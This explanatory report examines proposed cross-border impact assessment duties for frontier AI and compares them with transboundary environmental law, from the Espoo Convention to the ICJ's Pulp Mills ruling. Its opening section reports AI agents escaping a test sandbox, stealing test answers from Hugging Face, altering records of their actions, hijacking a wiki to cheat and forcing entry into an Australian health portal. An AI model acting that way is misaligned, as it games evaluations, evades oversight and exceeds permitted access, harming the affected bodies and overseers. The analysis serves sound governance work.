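# Cross-border impact assessment duties for frontier AI

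## What a cross-border assessment duty is

A cross-border impact assessment duty is an obligation to study, before an activity begins, what harm it may do in other countries, to tell those countries about that harm, and to hear their response. Whoever owes the duty may still go ahead afterwards. States already owe each other duties of this kind for projects such as dams and power stations, in Europe chiefly under the Espoo Convention of 1991. Newer proposals would extend the duty to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It would fall on the developer (the company or body that trains a model and decides on its release), on the government of the country where the developer works, or on both.

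### Two break-ins

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show the kind of harm at issue. Both involved AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little human supervision.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on models of the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack computer systems. *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, in Hindustan Times, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated the break-in, put the number of agents at about 700, and that OpenAI accepted the figure. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a way out, went looking for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's database (OpenAI, 2026). One of the models was a research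 prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face had by then caught the intruders itself.

The other break-in came before the one at Hugging Face and hit a government rather than a company. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient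 records. The company's security team had documented the episode by 12 August, but nobody outside OpenAI heard of it until September. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the episode nine days after the email arrived. A minister acknowledged in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

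In international law terms, Australia was the affected state, a state that an activity may harm. The United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was the state of origin, the state where the activity takes place or that controls it. At the start of June, Australia could have known from the news that OpenAI was building powerful agents. It could not have known that the company was running some of them internally with fewer safeguards than its public models, or that their work would take them to Australian government websites. (Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or acting outside its instructions.) Australia's security agencies did not detect the intrusion.

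OpenAI did not know either. It found the Medicare episode in August, when it reviewed old records, so an assessment written in May could not have named the Medicare portal. At best, it could have described the general risk that agents with web access and reduced safeguards may force their way in when a site refuses them access, and that this could happen on government sites. That would still have told Australia more than it knew, and the assessment could also have given each side a person to call.

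### The steps of the duty

A procedural duty is a duty to assess, notify, consult or publish. It does not restrict the final decision. A substantive duty is a duty to reach or avoid a result, such as a required level of safety. The full procedural duty is a sequence in which each step depends on the one before it.

An assessment begins with screening, when someone decides whether the activity is risky enough to need a study. This is hard for AI because nobody could write an assessment for every run. OpenAI found the Medicare episode in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. A workable screen would have to sort classes of activity, such as all agents that combine internet access with reduced safeguards. The threshold would have to be low enough for the duty to apply in some cases, but not so low that the developer writes assessments no one reads.

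The next step is the assessment itself, a study of who might be harmed, how, how badly and how probably, and of what would reduce the risk. The state of origin, or the developer, then notifies the states that the study identifies, early enough for their reply to matter. In the consultation that follows, those states can ask questions, supply facts about their own exposure and propose changes. They cannot veto the decision, but the decision-maker must hear them fairly and then give reasons for its decision, including its reasons for setting their objections aside. Finally, someone monitors the effects and reports if they are worse than the study predicted. The September email to Services Australia was part of this last step, but none of the earlier steps had been taken.

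Unlike other ways of controlling a dangerous activity, the procedural duty leaves the final decision with the party planning it. A cap takes away part of that decision by limiting a quantity, as the European Union limits the total greenhouse gas that its power stations and factories may emit. A ban forbids the activity. Australia, for example, bars developers from training models on its creative works without a licensing deal with the owners, a rule that OpenAI and Anthropic asked it to reconsider, according to The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*. A licence gives the decision to someone else, such as the regulator who must agree before a nuclear reactor can start up. The studies behind a licence can look just like an impact assessment, but a neighbour who objects to an impact assessment cannot stop the activity as a regulator can.

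Liability requires compensation for the harm a decision causes but does not regulate the decision itself. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, discusses an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have raised the questions of which country's courts could hear it and which country's law applied. Tran nevertheless thinks scholars have given liability too little attention compared with assessment, because even a sophisticated assessment cannot reliably foresee harms that appear only once a system is in use. The Medicare case supports this point. It is a reason to have both assessment and liability, since a court can order compensation for a hospital's losses but cannot undo the harm to its patients.

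One law can combine several of these tools. Australia announced in November that it would make AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (conduct that the developer did not intend). This is a procedural duty that applies only after the event. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the government also plans a substantive duty to have safety and security protections, with a regulator to impose penalties, and will consider changing the criminal law for serious misconduct.

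### Where AI activity reaches other countries

An AI activity can affect other states at three points in a model's life, and the duty would work differently at each.

The earliest stage at which a duty could apply is training and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened at this stage, as did the one in Australia, which arose in an internal capability test according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. CTech describes another episode, in which OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German wiki during tests and used it as a base for cheating. A duty that began only at release would never have covered the Hugging Face prototype, which was not going to be released. The affected states are also hardest to identify in advance during internal use, because an agent that gets onto the open internet can reach a server in any country. A developer can hardly notify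 every country before each test.

When a developer releases a model as a service, customers send requests to the model, which stays on computers the developer controls. The developer knows in which countries it offers the service, can watch for misuse, and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, so a state that receives a warning late can still get something changed. Harm can also reach countries without customers, because a user in one country can use the service against a target in another.

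The third point is the release of open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall them, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and every state is potentially affected. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a US company's open model, and the chatbot gives wrong health advice. The firm is answerable at home, but whether the US developer bears any responsibility is unsettled. Lessons from monitoring can be applied only to the next model, so an assessment must come before publication if it is to influence the release.

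### Evaluations

Much of the evidence in an AI impact assessment would come from evaluations, which are structured tests in which testers give a model a series of tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and score what it does. A capability evaluation measures how much the model could do at its most dangerous, and testers may remove safeguards for it, as OpenAI did in July. A safeguard evaluation leaves the protections on and measures how hard they are to bypass. Either kind is called a pre-deployment evaluation if it is done before release. The results apply to the conditions of the test. An expert quoted by Scimex after the Hugging Face incident warned that a model may behave very differently with other tools, more time or fewer safeguards, and that no single score can measure a danger that builds up over a chain of actions.

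The agents in July were trying to steal the answers, and a score earned that way does not measure what the testers intended. The investigators found that agents had also tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch this, but it may be getting less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

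An evaluation also lacks some of the information an impact assessment needs. A test can show that a model can break into a poorly defended server, but not how many such servers Australia has or what depends on them. Australia is much better placed to answer that than a laboratory in California, which is the practical reason for consulting affected states as well as informing them.

### Why some prefer procedure and others find it too weak

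A procedural duty appeals to governments because they give up little by accepting it. A cap on AI development would require them to agree on a number, and so on how dangerous the technology is. A duty to assess and notify can be acceptable to governments that disagree about both, since each still makes the final decisions about its own industry. The United States and China, which agree on little else about AI, have been discussing a channel for warning each other of incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that such a scheme can begin without mutual trust if both sides recognize that they are vulnerable (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Experts who spoke to VOA thought incident notification between the two countries was possible but did not expect comprehensive AI governance.

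Companies seem to reason the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. A month earlier, both had been asking Australia to reconsider its restriction on training data. This fits the claim that procedure is easier to agree on, but also the suspicion that companies accept procedure because it is only a small burden.

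Events in 2026 show what happens without a duty. OpenAI told the victim of the Hugging Face intrusion within a day of noticing it. After documenting the Australian breach, it took about a month to email Australia. In the German case, the company knew for weeks and made no public disclosure until Reuters broke the story. It then conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A legal duty would at least specify who must be notified, how soon and at what address. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. He proposed expanding the laws, so his criticism is of gaps in the existing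 procedural duties rather than of the approach itself.

Another critic, Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the US and China could easily set up a notification scheme but expects it to change little about their competition. He expects companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage and asks whether anyone will use the scheme well.

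The Hugging Face case raises a harder problem for supporters of assessment, because the people best able to act on the warning signs already had them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own systems had recorded several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, weeks before the break-in. According to the article, the company missed these signs or failed to act on them, and the tests continued.

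A defender of the duty can reply that the later steps are meant to deal with this, because someone who must send a foreign government written reasons for continuing has to read the warnings first. A sceptic will answer that a company under commercial pressure can write very good reasons for continuing. Argument alone cannot settle the matter, because it depends on whether people act differently when the law makes them look for harm abroad but lets them proceed regardless.

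## How transboundary environmental assessment works

The most detailed written versions of such a duty are in environmental law. The United States developed the first legal requirement for environmental impact assessment in the 1970s, other countries followed, and governments then began writing it into treaties. Most of these treaty promises are short and hedged. *The International Law of Environmental Impact Assessment* (Craik, 2008) dates the earliest to 1978, when the states around the Persian Gulf agreed only to "endeavor" to include an assessment in their coastal planning. Craik found just two binding treaties with detailed rules for running an assessment, the Espoo Convention and a protocol on Antarctica. Treaty texts are good evidence of what governments were willing to promise each other and how much freedom they kept, but they cannot show whether governments keep their promises.

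### The Espoo procedure

Governments adopted the convention in Espoo, Finland, in February 1991 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose members also include countries in North America and Central Asia. It entered into force in 1997 and had 45 parties, including the European Union, by September 2019, according to Aulavuo's guide, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2020). UNECE's publication of the same title (2017) contains the amended treaty text.

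Suppose a company wants to build a coal-fired power station 20 kilometres from a border. Under article 2 of the Espoo Convention, the procedure applies if the project is listed in appendix I and is likely to cause a significant adverse impact in another party. Some of the list's 22 entries have exact thresholds, such as power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts, airports with a main runway of 2,100 metres or more, and farms with more than 900 places for sows. Others give only an adjective, such as "large" dams and "major" quarries. UNECE's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* suggests that neighbouring countries agree on thresholds between themselves.

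A list is easy to apply but leaves some projects out. Two states can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed, using criteria such as its size, its location and its effects on people (article 2(5) and appendix III). If the state of origin does not agree, the convention gives its neighbour no way to add the project. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Procedure* (2013) describes this as a gap. EU members can ask each other for notification of any project likely to have a significant effect on their environment, but they are not guaranteed that right with a neighbour outside the EU.

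The definitions in Article 1 also limit the procedure to activities that need a decision from a public authority under national law. A power station needs a permit, so the assessment must be finished before the authority grants it. If a company may start an activity without permission, the procedure does not apply, because there is no decision for the assessment to precede.

The word "likely" gives the state of origin room to conclude that a project will have no serious effects across the border. UNECE advises states to notify even when the likelihood is low, because a neighbour that finds out later may demand information about a project that is already past the assessment stage. The European Commission interprets the duty more strictly, saying a state must notify unless it can exclude a significant impact with certainty. Neither guide is binding, but the Commission's sets a much harder test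 for not notifying than the treaty's wording suggests.

Next, under article 3, the state of origin must notify the affected state as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The notice must describe the project and what the state of origin knows of its possible effects abroad, explain what kind of decision is coming, and set a reasonable time for a reply.

Each party names a point of contact for these notices, and the convention's secretariat keeps the list. OpenAI had no such list to use when it reported the Medicare intrusion.

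The affected state must then say whether it wants to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, the rest of the procedure no longer applies, and the state of origin decides under its own law whether to carry out an assessment (article 3(4)). UNECE knows of several cases in which the affected state asked only to be kept informed. A state that takes part must, on request, promptly supply information it can reasonably obtain about its own environment, such as the condition of a lake downwind of the power station.

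Article 4 and appendix II set the minimum contents of the assessment. In EU practice the developer writes it. It must describe:

- the project and its purpose, and the environment it is likely to affect;
- reasonable alternatives, where appropriate, including not building it;
- the possible effects, an estimate of how significant they are, and measures to keep them to a minimum;
- the methods of prediction, the assumptions behind them and the data;
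- gaps in knowledge and uncertainties that the authors met;
- plans for monitoring, where appropriate, and a summary for non-specialists.

The requirements to disclose methods and gaps in knowledge matter most to foreign readers. If an assessment concludes that smoke will disperse, a neighbouring country's scientists can do little with the conclusion alone. They can check it if they also have the wind data and the model, and they can start with any gaps the assessment discloses.

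Both the public and the government of the affected state can comment. The state of origin must give that public an opportunity equivalent to the one it gives its own (article 2(6)), and both states must arrange for the documents to reach the areas likely to be affected. Comments can go directly to the authority that will decide on the permit, and must arrive a reasonable time before it decides. The convention has no rule on who translates the documents. UNECE lists translation and cost sharing among the matters neighbouring states could discuss before a case arises.

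Once the documents are complete, the two governments consult (article 5). They can discuss alternatives to the project (including abandoning it), ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring at the state of origin's expense. They agree at the start how long the talks will last, so neither side can prolong them indefinitely.

The state of origin then makes the final decision. Under article 6 it must take "due account" of the assessment, the public comments and the consultations, and must send the affected state the decision with its reasons. The convention does not define "due account". An authority that ignored the comments would plainly be in breach, but one that considered them, rejected them all and explained why would probably not be. The affected state has no veto, as Aulavuo notes. If either state obtains important new information about the cross-border effects before work begins, it must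 immediately inform the other, and either can then ask for talks on whether to revise the decision.

Monitoring is the weakest step because Article 7 requires a study after the project only if the states decide that one is needed, although any of them can insist on discussing it. If a study finds significant harm across the border, the state that learns of it must inform the other at once, and they must consult on what to do. One stated purpose of these studies is to check earlier predictions so that future assessments of similar projects improve.

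Lawyers disagree about whether the convention imposes anything beyond procedural duties. Article 2(1) commits parties to take "all appropriate and effective measures" against significant harm across borders, which sounds like a duty to reach a result. John Knox, a legal scholar whom Craik discusses, thinks it adds no substantive obligation, because the wording is vague and no state can be forced to let a court interpret it. Craik replies that the provision was not meant to settle who pays after an accident, and that a duty to prevent harm can bind a state without a rule on compensation. The dispute has little practical effect for the owner of the power station, since neither reading gives the authority a limit for smoke.

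Secrecy is a more practical limit, because article 2(8) of the convention preserves national laws that protect information whose release would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security. The convention does not require a state that relies on this exception to provide a summary instead.

### When the affected state hears nothing

If a government learns of a listed project from the press, it can ask the state of origin under article 3(7) for enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If the two states agree that it is, the ordinary procedure begins. If they disagree, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission, unless they agree on another method.

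The commission has three members. Each side appoints an expert, and the two experts choose a president. The president must not be a national or resident of either country, work for either, or have dealt with the matter before. The commission must give its opinion within two months, or four if it needs an extension, and must base it on accepted scientific principles. The two states normally split the cost.

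A government cannot block the inquiry by refusing to take part. If it fails to appoint an expert, UNECE's executive secretary eventually appoints one, and the commission can finish its work without hearing from that government. The time limits for these appointments add up to about six months, so an uncooperative government could make the whole process last about ten months. The inquiry rules do not require it to stop building in the meantime.

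The commission gives an advisory opinion only on whether the project is likely to cause significant harm across the border, not on whether it should go ahead. The opinion is still useful to the affected state, because all its other rights depend on such harm being likely, and a government that rejects a neutral finding has to do so openly.

Besides the inquiry, the parties review each other's compliance through a procedure that the treaty describes as non-adversarial and meant to assist (article 14 bis). A state can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice or to binding arbitration only if both sides have accepted that route in advance.

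### The 2001 articles on preventing harm

The Espoo Convention binds only its parties. The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN General Assembly, wrote rules meant for every state. It took up the subject in 1978 and finished in 2001 with 19 articles and a commentary, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The General Assembly only took note of the articles, according to their last rapporteur in Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. They never became a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary law. The International Court of Justice held in the Pulp Mills case in 2010 that customary law includes a duty to assess.

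The commission considered listing the activities covered by the articles but decided against it. Its commentary explains that any list would soon be outdated because technology changes quickly, and that the danger of most activities depends on how and where people carry them out. The articles instead apply to any lawful activity whose physical consequences risk causing significant harm in another state. This definition covers projects that nobody had thought of in 2001, but each government has to identify them itself.

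Article 2 defines that risk as a range, from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. A factory that will almost certainly foul a shared river is an example of the first, and a reactor that will almost certainly run safely for decades is an example of the second. A very low probability of harm that is merely significant falls outside the range. The test is the combined effect of probability and magnitude, though the commission attached no figures to either. It used "significant" to mean more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. The harm must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, industry or farming.

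Under the commentary's test, an activity carries a risk of harm if a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known of that risk, even if the people running the activity did not. A state therefore cannot avoid its duties by failing to look for risks. Harm that no informed observer could have foreseen does not prove that the activity was risky. The test applies throughout the life of an activity, because a safe reservoir can become dangerous after an earthquake, or when engineers discover a flaw in its design.

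Under article 6, the state of origin must require its own prior authorisation for every activity the articles cover, for major changes to such an activity, and for activities already under way. The Espoo Convention instead relies on permit procedures that already exist in national law. The full duty under the commission's scheme therefore includes a licence, but the state of origin issues it, and the neighbouring state's role is still to be informed and to give its views.

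The state must base its authorisation on an assessment of the possible harm abroad to people, property and the environment (article 7). The commission left the rest of the assessment's contents to national law. It expected operators to carry out most of the assessment, but the state must choose an authority to evaluate the result. The state must also accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions, and could not later defend itself by blaming the operator's consultants.

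If the assessment shows a risk, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment, including the raw data and the analysis. It must then wait up to six months for their reply before it decides (article 8), which is a small delay for a dam that takes ten years to build. The Espoo Convention has no fixed waiting period.

Any of the states can then ask for consultations to find measures acceptable to both sides (article 9). Article 10 lists factors for them to weigh: the degree of risk, the value of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention, whether the affected state will pay part of that cost, and the standards the affected state applies to the same activity at home. The last factor matters because a government that lets its own factories discharge freely into a river has a weak case for demanding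 stricter controls from its neighbour.

If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead. The commission reasoned that any other rule would in effect give the affected state a veto. It cited the Lake Lanoux arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal had warned that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith. The state of origin must still take its neighbour's interests into account. The commentary calls this a measure of self-regulation, and it depends heavily on goodwill.

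A state that has received no notice is better off in one respect under the articles than under the Espoo Convention. It must first give documented reasons for believing that it is at risk, and the state of origin must give its own documented reasons if it disagrees. During the consultations that follow, the affected state can ask for feasible steps to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", for a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period (article 11). This temporary suspension is the closest the articles come to letting a foreign government stop an activity.

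The secrecy exception in article 14 is narrower than the one in the Espoo Convention. A state may withhold information that is vital to its national security, or that would expose industrial secrets or intellectual property, but it must still provide as much as it can. The commentary's examples of what it can provide are a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm. A government could therefore keep a reactor's design secret, but it could not refuse to tell its neighbour how far away an accident might contaminate farmland. The articles provide no independent check on whether the withheld information was vital.

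In an emergency, the state of origin must notify the states at risk without delay and by the fastest means it has (article 17). The commentary takes "without delay" to mean immediately upon learning of the emergency. In a dispute over the articles, the states have six months to agree on a method of settlement. If they fail to agree, any of them can demand a fact-finding commission. The states must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not follow it.

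The commission struggled to decide what should follow when a state skips a step. Pemmaraju recounts that the first rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that such a failure should not in itself give the affected state any right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that sentence but would have allowed redress only if harm followed. Under the final commentary, a failure to take preventive steps does not make the activity itself unlawful, though it can make the state responsible for breaching its obligations. A neighbouring state that discovers a missing assessment before any harm occurs can therefore complain about the omission, but cannot treat the activity, such as a dam, as illegal.

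### Harm with no single neighbour

Both instruments work only if someone can identify the affected state. This is often impossible for harm to the high seas or the atmosphere, and the drafters largely left such cases out. The Espoo Convention excludes impacts "exclusively of a global nature". The 2001 articles cover harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control. The Institute of International Law (2023) noted in a preparatory report that this includes damage to that state's ships and platforms on the high seas, but the articles do not cover the sea itself. Barbosa had considered going further. Pemmaraju explains that harm to the global commons did not fit easily into the project when no state had suffered a measurable loss, and that governments usually dealt with such harm by banning particular substances or activities.

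Craik describes a 1978 draft treaty from the US Senate that would have had states consult the UN Environment Programme when there was no neighbouring state to consult. The Programme could also have started consultations itself. Governments did not take up the idea. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea instead requires states to assess, "as far as practicable", activities that may cause serious harm to the marine environment and to communicate the results, but it contains little detail on how to do so.

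The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, known as the BBNJ Agreement or High Seas Treaty, adds much of the procedural detail. States adopted it in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. A state must screen an activity under its jurisdiction or control if the activity may have more than a minor or transitory effect on the marine environment, or if its effects are unknown or poorly understood. A full assessment follows if the screening gives reasonable grounds for believing that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. This higher threshold comes from the 1982 convention.

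Under the BBNJ Agreement, a lack of knowledge about a project's effects triggers screening, though it does not by itself lead to a full assessment. The Espoo Convention differs in that a developer who knows little about the effects can more easily argue that harm is not "likely".

Under the agreement, states post their plans in a shared online clearing house instead of writing to a neighbour. They must give all states a chance to take part, especially coastal states next to the activity when they are among those most affected. If a government decides after screening that no full assessment is needed, it must publish the information behind that decision. Other parties then have 40 days to register concerns, and the agreement's scientific and technical body can make recommendations, but neither can overrule the government.

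The state that controls the activity also decides whether it may proceed. It may authorise the activity only after determining that it has made all reasonable efforts to ensure that the activity can be carried out in a way consistent with preventing significant adverse impacts. This comes close to imposing a substantive duty, but the government that wants the activity judges its own efforts. Monitoring is compulsory, unlike under the Espoo Convention. If serious effects appear that were not foreseen in the assessment, the state must review its authorisation, notify the other parties and the public, and require measures to deal with the harm or halt the activity, as appropriate.

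In August 2025 the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, proposed general rules for all areas beyond national jurisdiction, including the atmosphere outside national airspace. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* keeps the 2001 definition of risk, which includes a low probability of disaster, and adds long-term impacts. A state would have to ensure that an assessment is done when there are "plausible indications" that a proposed activity may cause harm, a lower threshold than "likely". If the assessment shows a risk, the state would have to notify all other states, directly or through an international organisation, and consult in good faith.

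The resolution's largest step is to let any state hold another responsible for a breach without showing that it has suffered harm itself. Under article 7, states owe these duties to the international community as a whole, which answers the old objection that damage to the commons has no victim. Article 7 does less to make the consultation useful, because a notice sent to every government may get a careful reading from none of them. A downriver state knows its own fisheries and has a strong reason to read the documents. The resolution also has no waiting period and no rule for what happens when consultations fail. It is not binding, and its preamble refers to both clarifying and developing the law, so some of it describes what the Institute's members think the law should become.

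The main differences between the three main instruments are as follows.

| | Espoo Convention (1991) | International Law Commission's articles (2001) | BBNJ Agreement (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed project likely to cause significant adverse impact in another party | A risk of significant harm in another state, including a low probability of disaster | Screening if effects may be more than minor or transitory, or are poorly understood; full assessment on reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm may follow |
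| **Who assesses** | The state of origin ensures an assessment, which the developer usually writes | Usually the operator; the state of origin answers for the conclusions | The state with jurisdiction or control over the activity |
| **Who is told** | Affected states and the public in the areas at risk | States likely to be affected and the public at risk | All states and the public, through a clearing house |
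| **Who decides** | The state of origin, taking "due account" of the results | The state of origin, after waiting up to six months for a reply | The state with jurisdiction or control, once it finds that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm |
| **What happens on disagreement** | An inquiry commission can advise on whether harm is likely; the state of origin may proceed but must give reasons | The state of origin may proceed but must consider the other state's interests; either can later demand a fact-finding commission | The scientific and technical body can make recommendations; legal disputes go through the law of the sea convention's settlement system |

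## What courts have ruled when states skipped an assessment

The rule that a state must consult its neighbour but does not need its consent goes back to the Lac Lanoux award of 1957. The water of Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, runs into Spain. France wanted to divert it through a power station and return the same amount to the river before the border, and Spain said that France needed its consent. The arbitral tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take Spanish interests into account, but could then decide alone. France had consulted Spain, so the tribunal found no breach, and France built the scheme.

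The law on causing harm developed separately, starting with the Trail Smelter arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the law student Advitiya Pathak, follows both lines of law until they came together in a case about the River Uruguay.

### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

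The river forms the border between Argentina and Uruguay. Under a 1975 treaty, a state planning works that could affect the river must first inform a joint commission, which has 30 days to judge whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If it might, or if the commission cannot agree, the planning state must notify its neighbour, which has 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objects, the two states have another 180 days to negotiate. Without extensions, the procedure takes at most about 13 months.

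*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), describes how Uruguay skipped much of the required assessment process. In July 2002 the Spanish company ENCE gave the Uruguayan authorities an environmental impact assessment for a pulp mill near the town of Fray Bentos. The two countries' joint river commission asked Uruguay for the assessment that October and again in April 2003, but received a summary written for the public. Uruguay authorised the mill on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the full assessment 18 days later.

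In February 2005 Uruguay authorised a second mill a few kilometres downstream, for the Finnish company Botnia, without having sent the commission any documents about it. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) ranks this mill among the largest in the world.

The two governments then held 12 meetings between August 2005 and January 2006. While they talked, Uruguay let Botnia start building the foundations and a chimney. The talks failed, and Argentina sued in May 2006. According to the ICJ's overview of the case, the court refused in July to order a halt to construction while it considered the dispute. In November, groups of Argentine citizens began blockading a bridge over the river, and the court also refused Uruguay's request for an order about the blockade. Botnia's mill opened in November 2007, almost two and a half years before the judgment.

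The judges found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay had argued that the companies told the commission about the mills, but the court held that information from a company cannot replace information from the state (paragraph 110). Uruguay could not rely on its own legislation, which it said allowed it to authorise the mills first, because a state cannot use national law to excuse the breach of a treaty (paragraph 121). The court also rejected Uruguay's argument that the early building work was preparatory. A state must neither build nor authorise building while the procedure is running, because otherwise there would be nothing left to negotiate about (paragraphs 143 to 148).

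Argentina wanted that standstill on construction to last until the court had ruled, but the judges refused. They held that Uruguay could build at its own risk once the talks had failed, on 3 February 2006, and that the treaty did not give the court the final decision on whether a mill should be built (paragraphs 154 to 157).

The findings above applied a treaty between two countries. The finding that other states cite, in paragraph 204, concerns general international law. Customary law gives states a duty of prevention, which requires them to take care that activities under their control do not significantly harm other states. They do not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, and courts judge compliance by a standard of care called due diligence. The ICJ held that an environmental impact assessment "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" when a planned industrial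 activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. It added that a state planning works liable to affect the river or its water quality would not be acting diligently if it skipped the assessment.

Uruguay accepted that it had to assess the mill, but the two sides disagreed about what the assessment had to contain. The judges based the new requirement on how widely states had accepted the practice of impact assessment, but they did not survey that practice.

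Argentina lost its argument about what the assessment had to contain. It relied on the Espoo Convention, to which neither country was a party, and on UN guidelines from 1987, which were not binding. The court concluded in paragraph 205 that each state decides what an assessment must contain, in its legislation or in the permit process, taking into account the project's size and likely effects. International law added little more than the requirements that the assessment come before the project and that monitoring continue once it is running. The court found that the texts Argentina cited created no duty to consult the people living nearby (paragraph 216), although it accepted that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks.

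Argentina also claimed that the mill was polluting the river. It argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, but the court left the burden of proof on Argentina (paragraph 164). Some of Argentina's evidence was weak. Its monitoring team had caught a fish with raised levels of dioxins, but the species migrates over long distances and other factories discharge into the same water. The court found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its substantive duties.

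Argentina argued that Uruguay could not break the procedural rules and still comply with the substantive ones, because it regarded the two as indivisible. The court held that they have a "functional link" but that a state answers for each separately (paragraph 79). A government can skip every consultation without causing harm, and it can also pollute the river after consulting properly.

That separation decided the remedy. Argentina had asked the court to have the mill dismantled, to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming, and to make Uruguay guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future. The court only declared that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules, and considered that declaration sufficient satisfaction. The judges reasoned that dismantling the mill would be inappropriate because Uruguay had been free to build after the talks ended and had breached no substantive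 duty (paragraph 275). The mill kept running, although Uruguay had accepted early in the case that it might have to tear it down if it lost.

Argentina did not obtain even a short halt to construction from the court. At a meeting with Argentina's president in March 2006, Uruguay's president asked both companies, ENCE and Botnia, to suspend work. ENCE stopped for 90 days and Botnia for ten. In September 2006, ENCE announced that it would not build its mill on the planned site, although no court had ordered it to stop.

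### A road, a dredging programme and a spring

In the next case, Nicaragua and Costa Rica each said that the other should have carried out an assessment before starting its project on their border, the San Juan River. Nicaragua was dredging the river's lower stretch for shipping, and Costa Rica was building a road of nearly 160 kilometres, about 108 of them along the river bank.

The court joined the cases and in December 2015 set out the order of the steps, which Brunnée summarises in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*. Before starting an activity, a state must screen it to "ascertain if there is a risk of significant transboundary harm". If the risk exists, the state must carry out a full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, due diligence may require the state to notify and consult the neighbour.

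In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the ICJ found that Nicaragua's dredging posed no risk of significant cross-border harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to assess it or notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica's road did pose such a risk, and the court found that Costa Rica had breached its duty by building it without an assessment. As in 2010, there was no proof of significant harm, and the court found that neither project breached a substantive environmental duty. The remedy was again a declaration. Costa Rica did not have to pay compensation for the missing assessment or remove the road.

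Nicaragua had also carried out works on land that the court found to be Costa Rican, and in 2018 the court did order it to pay for the physical damage there. CounterVortex's *Setbacks for Nicaragua canal project* puts the sum at nearly $380,000, for removing close to 300 trees and clearing 6.19 hectares of vegetation in a protected wetland.

In the 2015 ruling, the judges saw no need to ask whether Costa Rica should have notified Nicaragua, because it had done no assessment. Brunnée finds it unclear whether they thought the duty to notify arises only after an assessment has found a risk. If they did, a state that skips the assessment also avoids judgment on the later steps, which rewards governments for not looking for risks.

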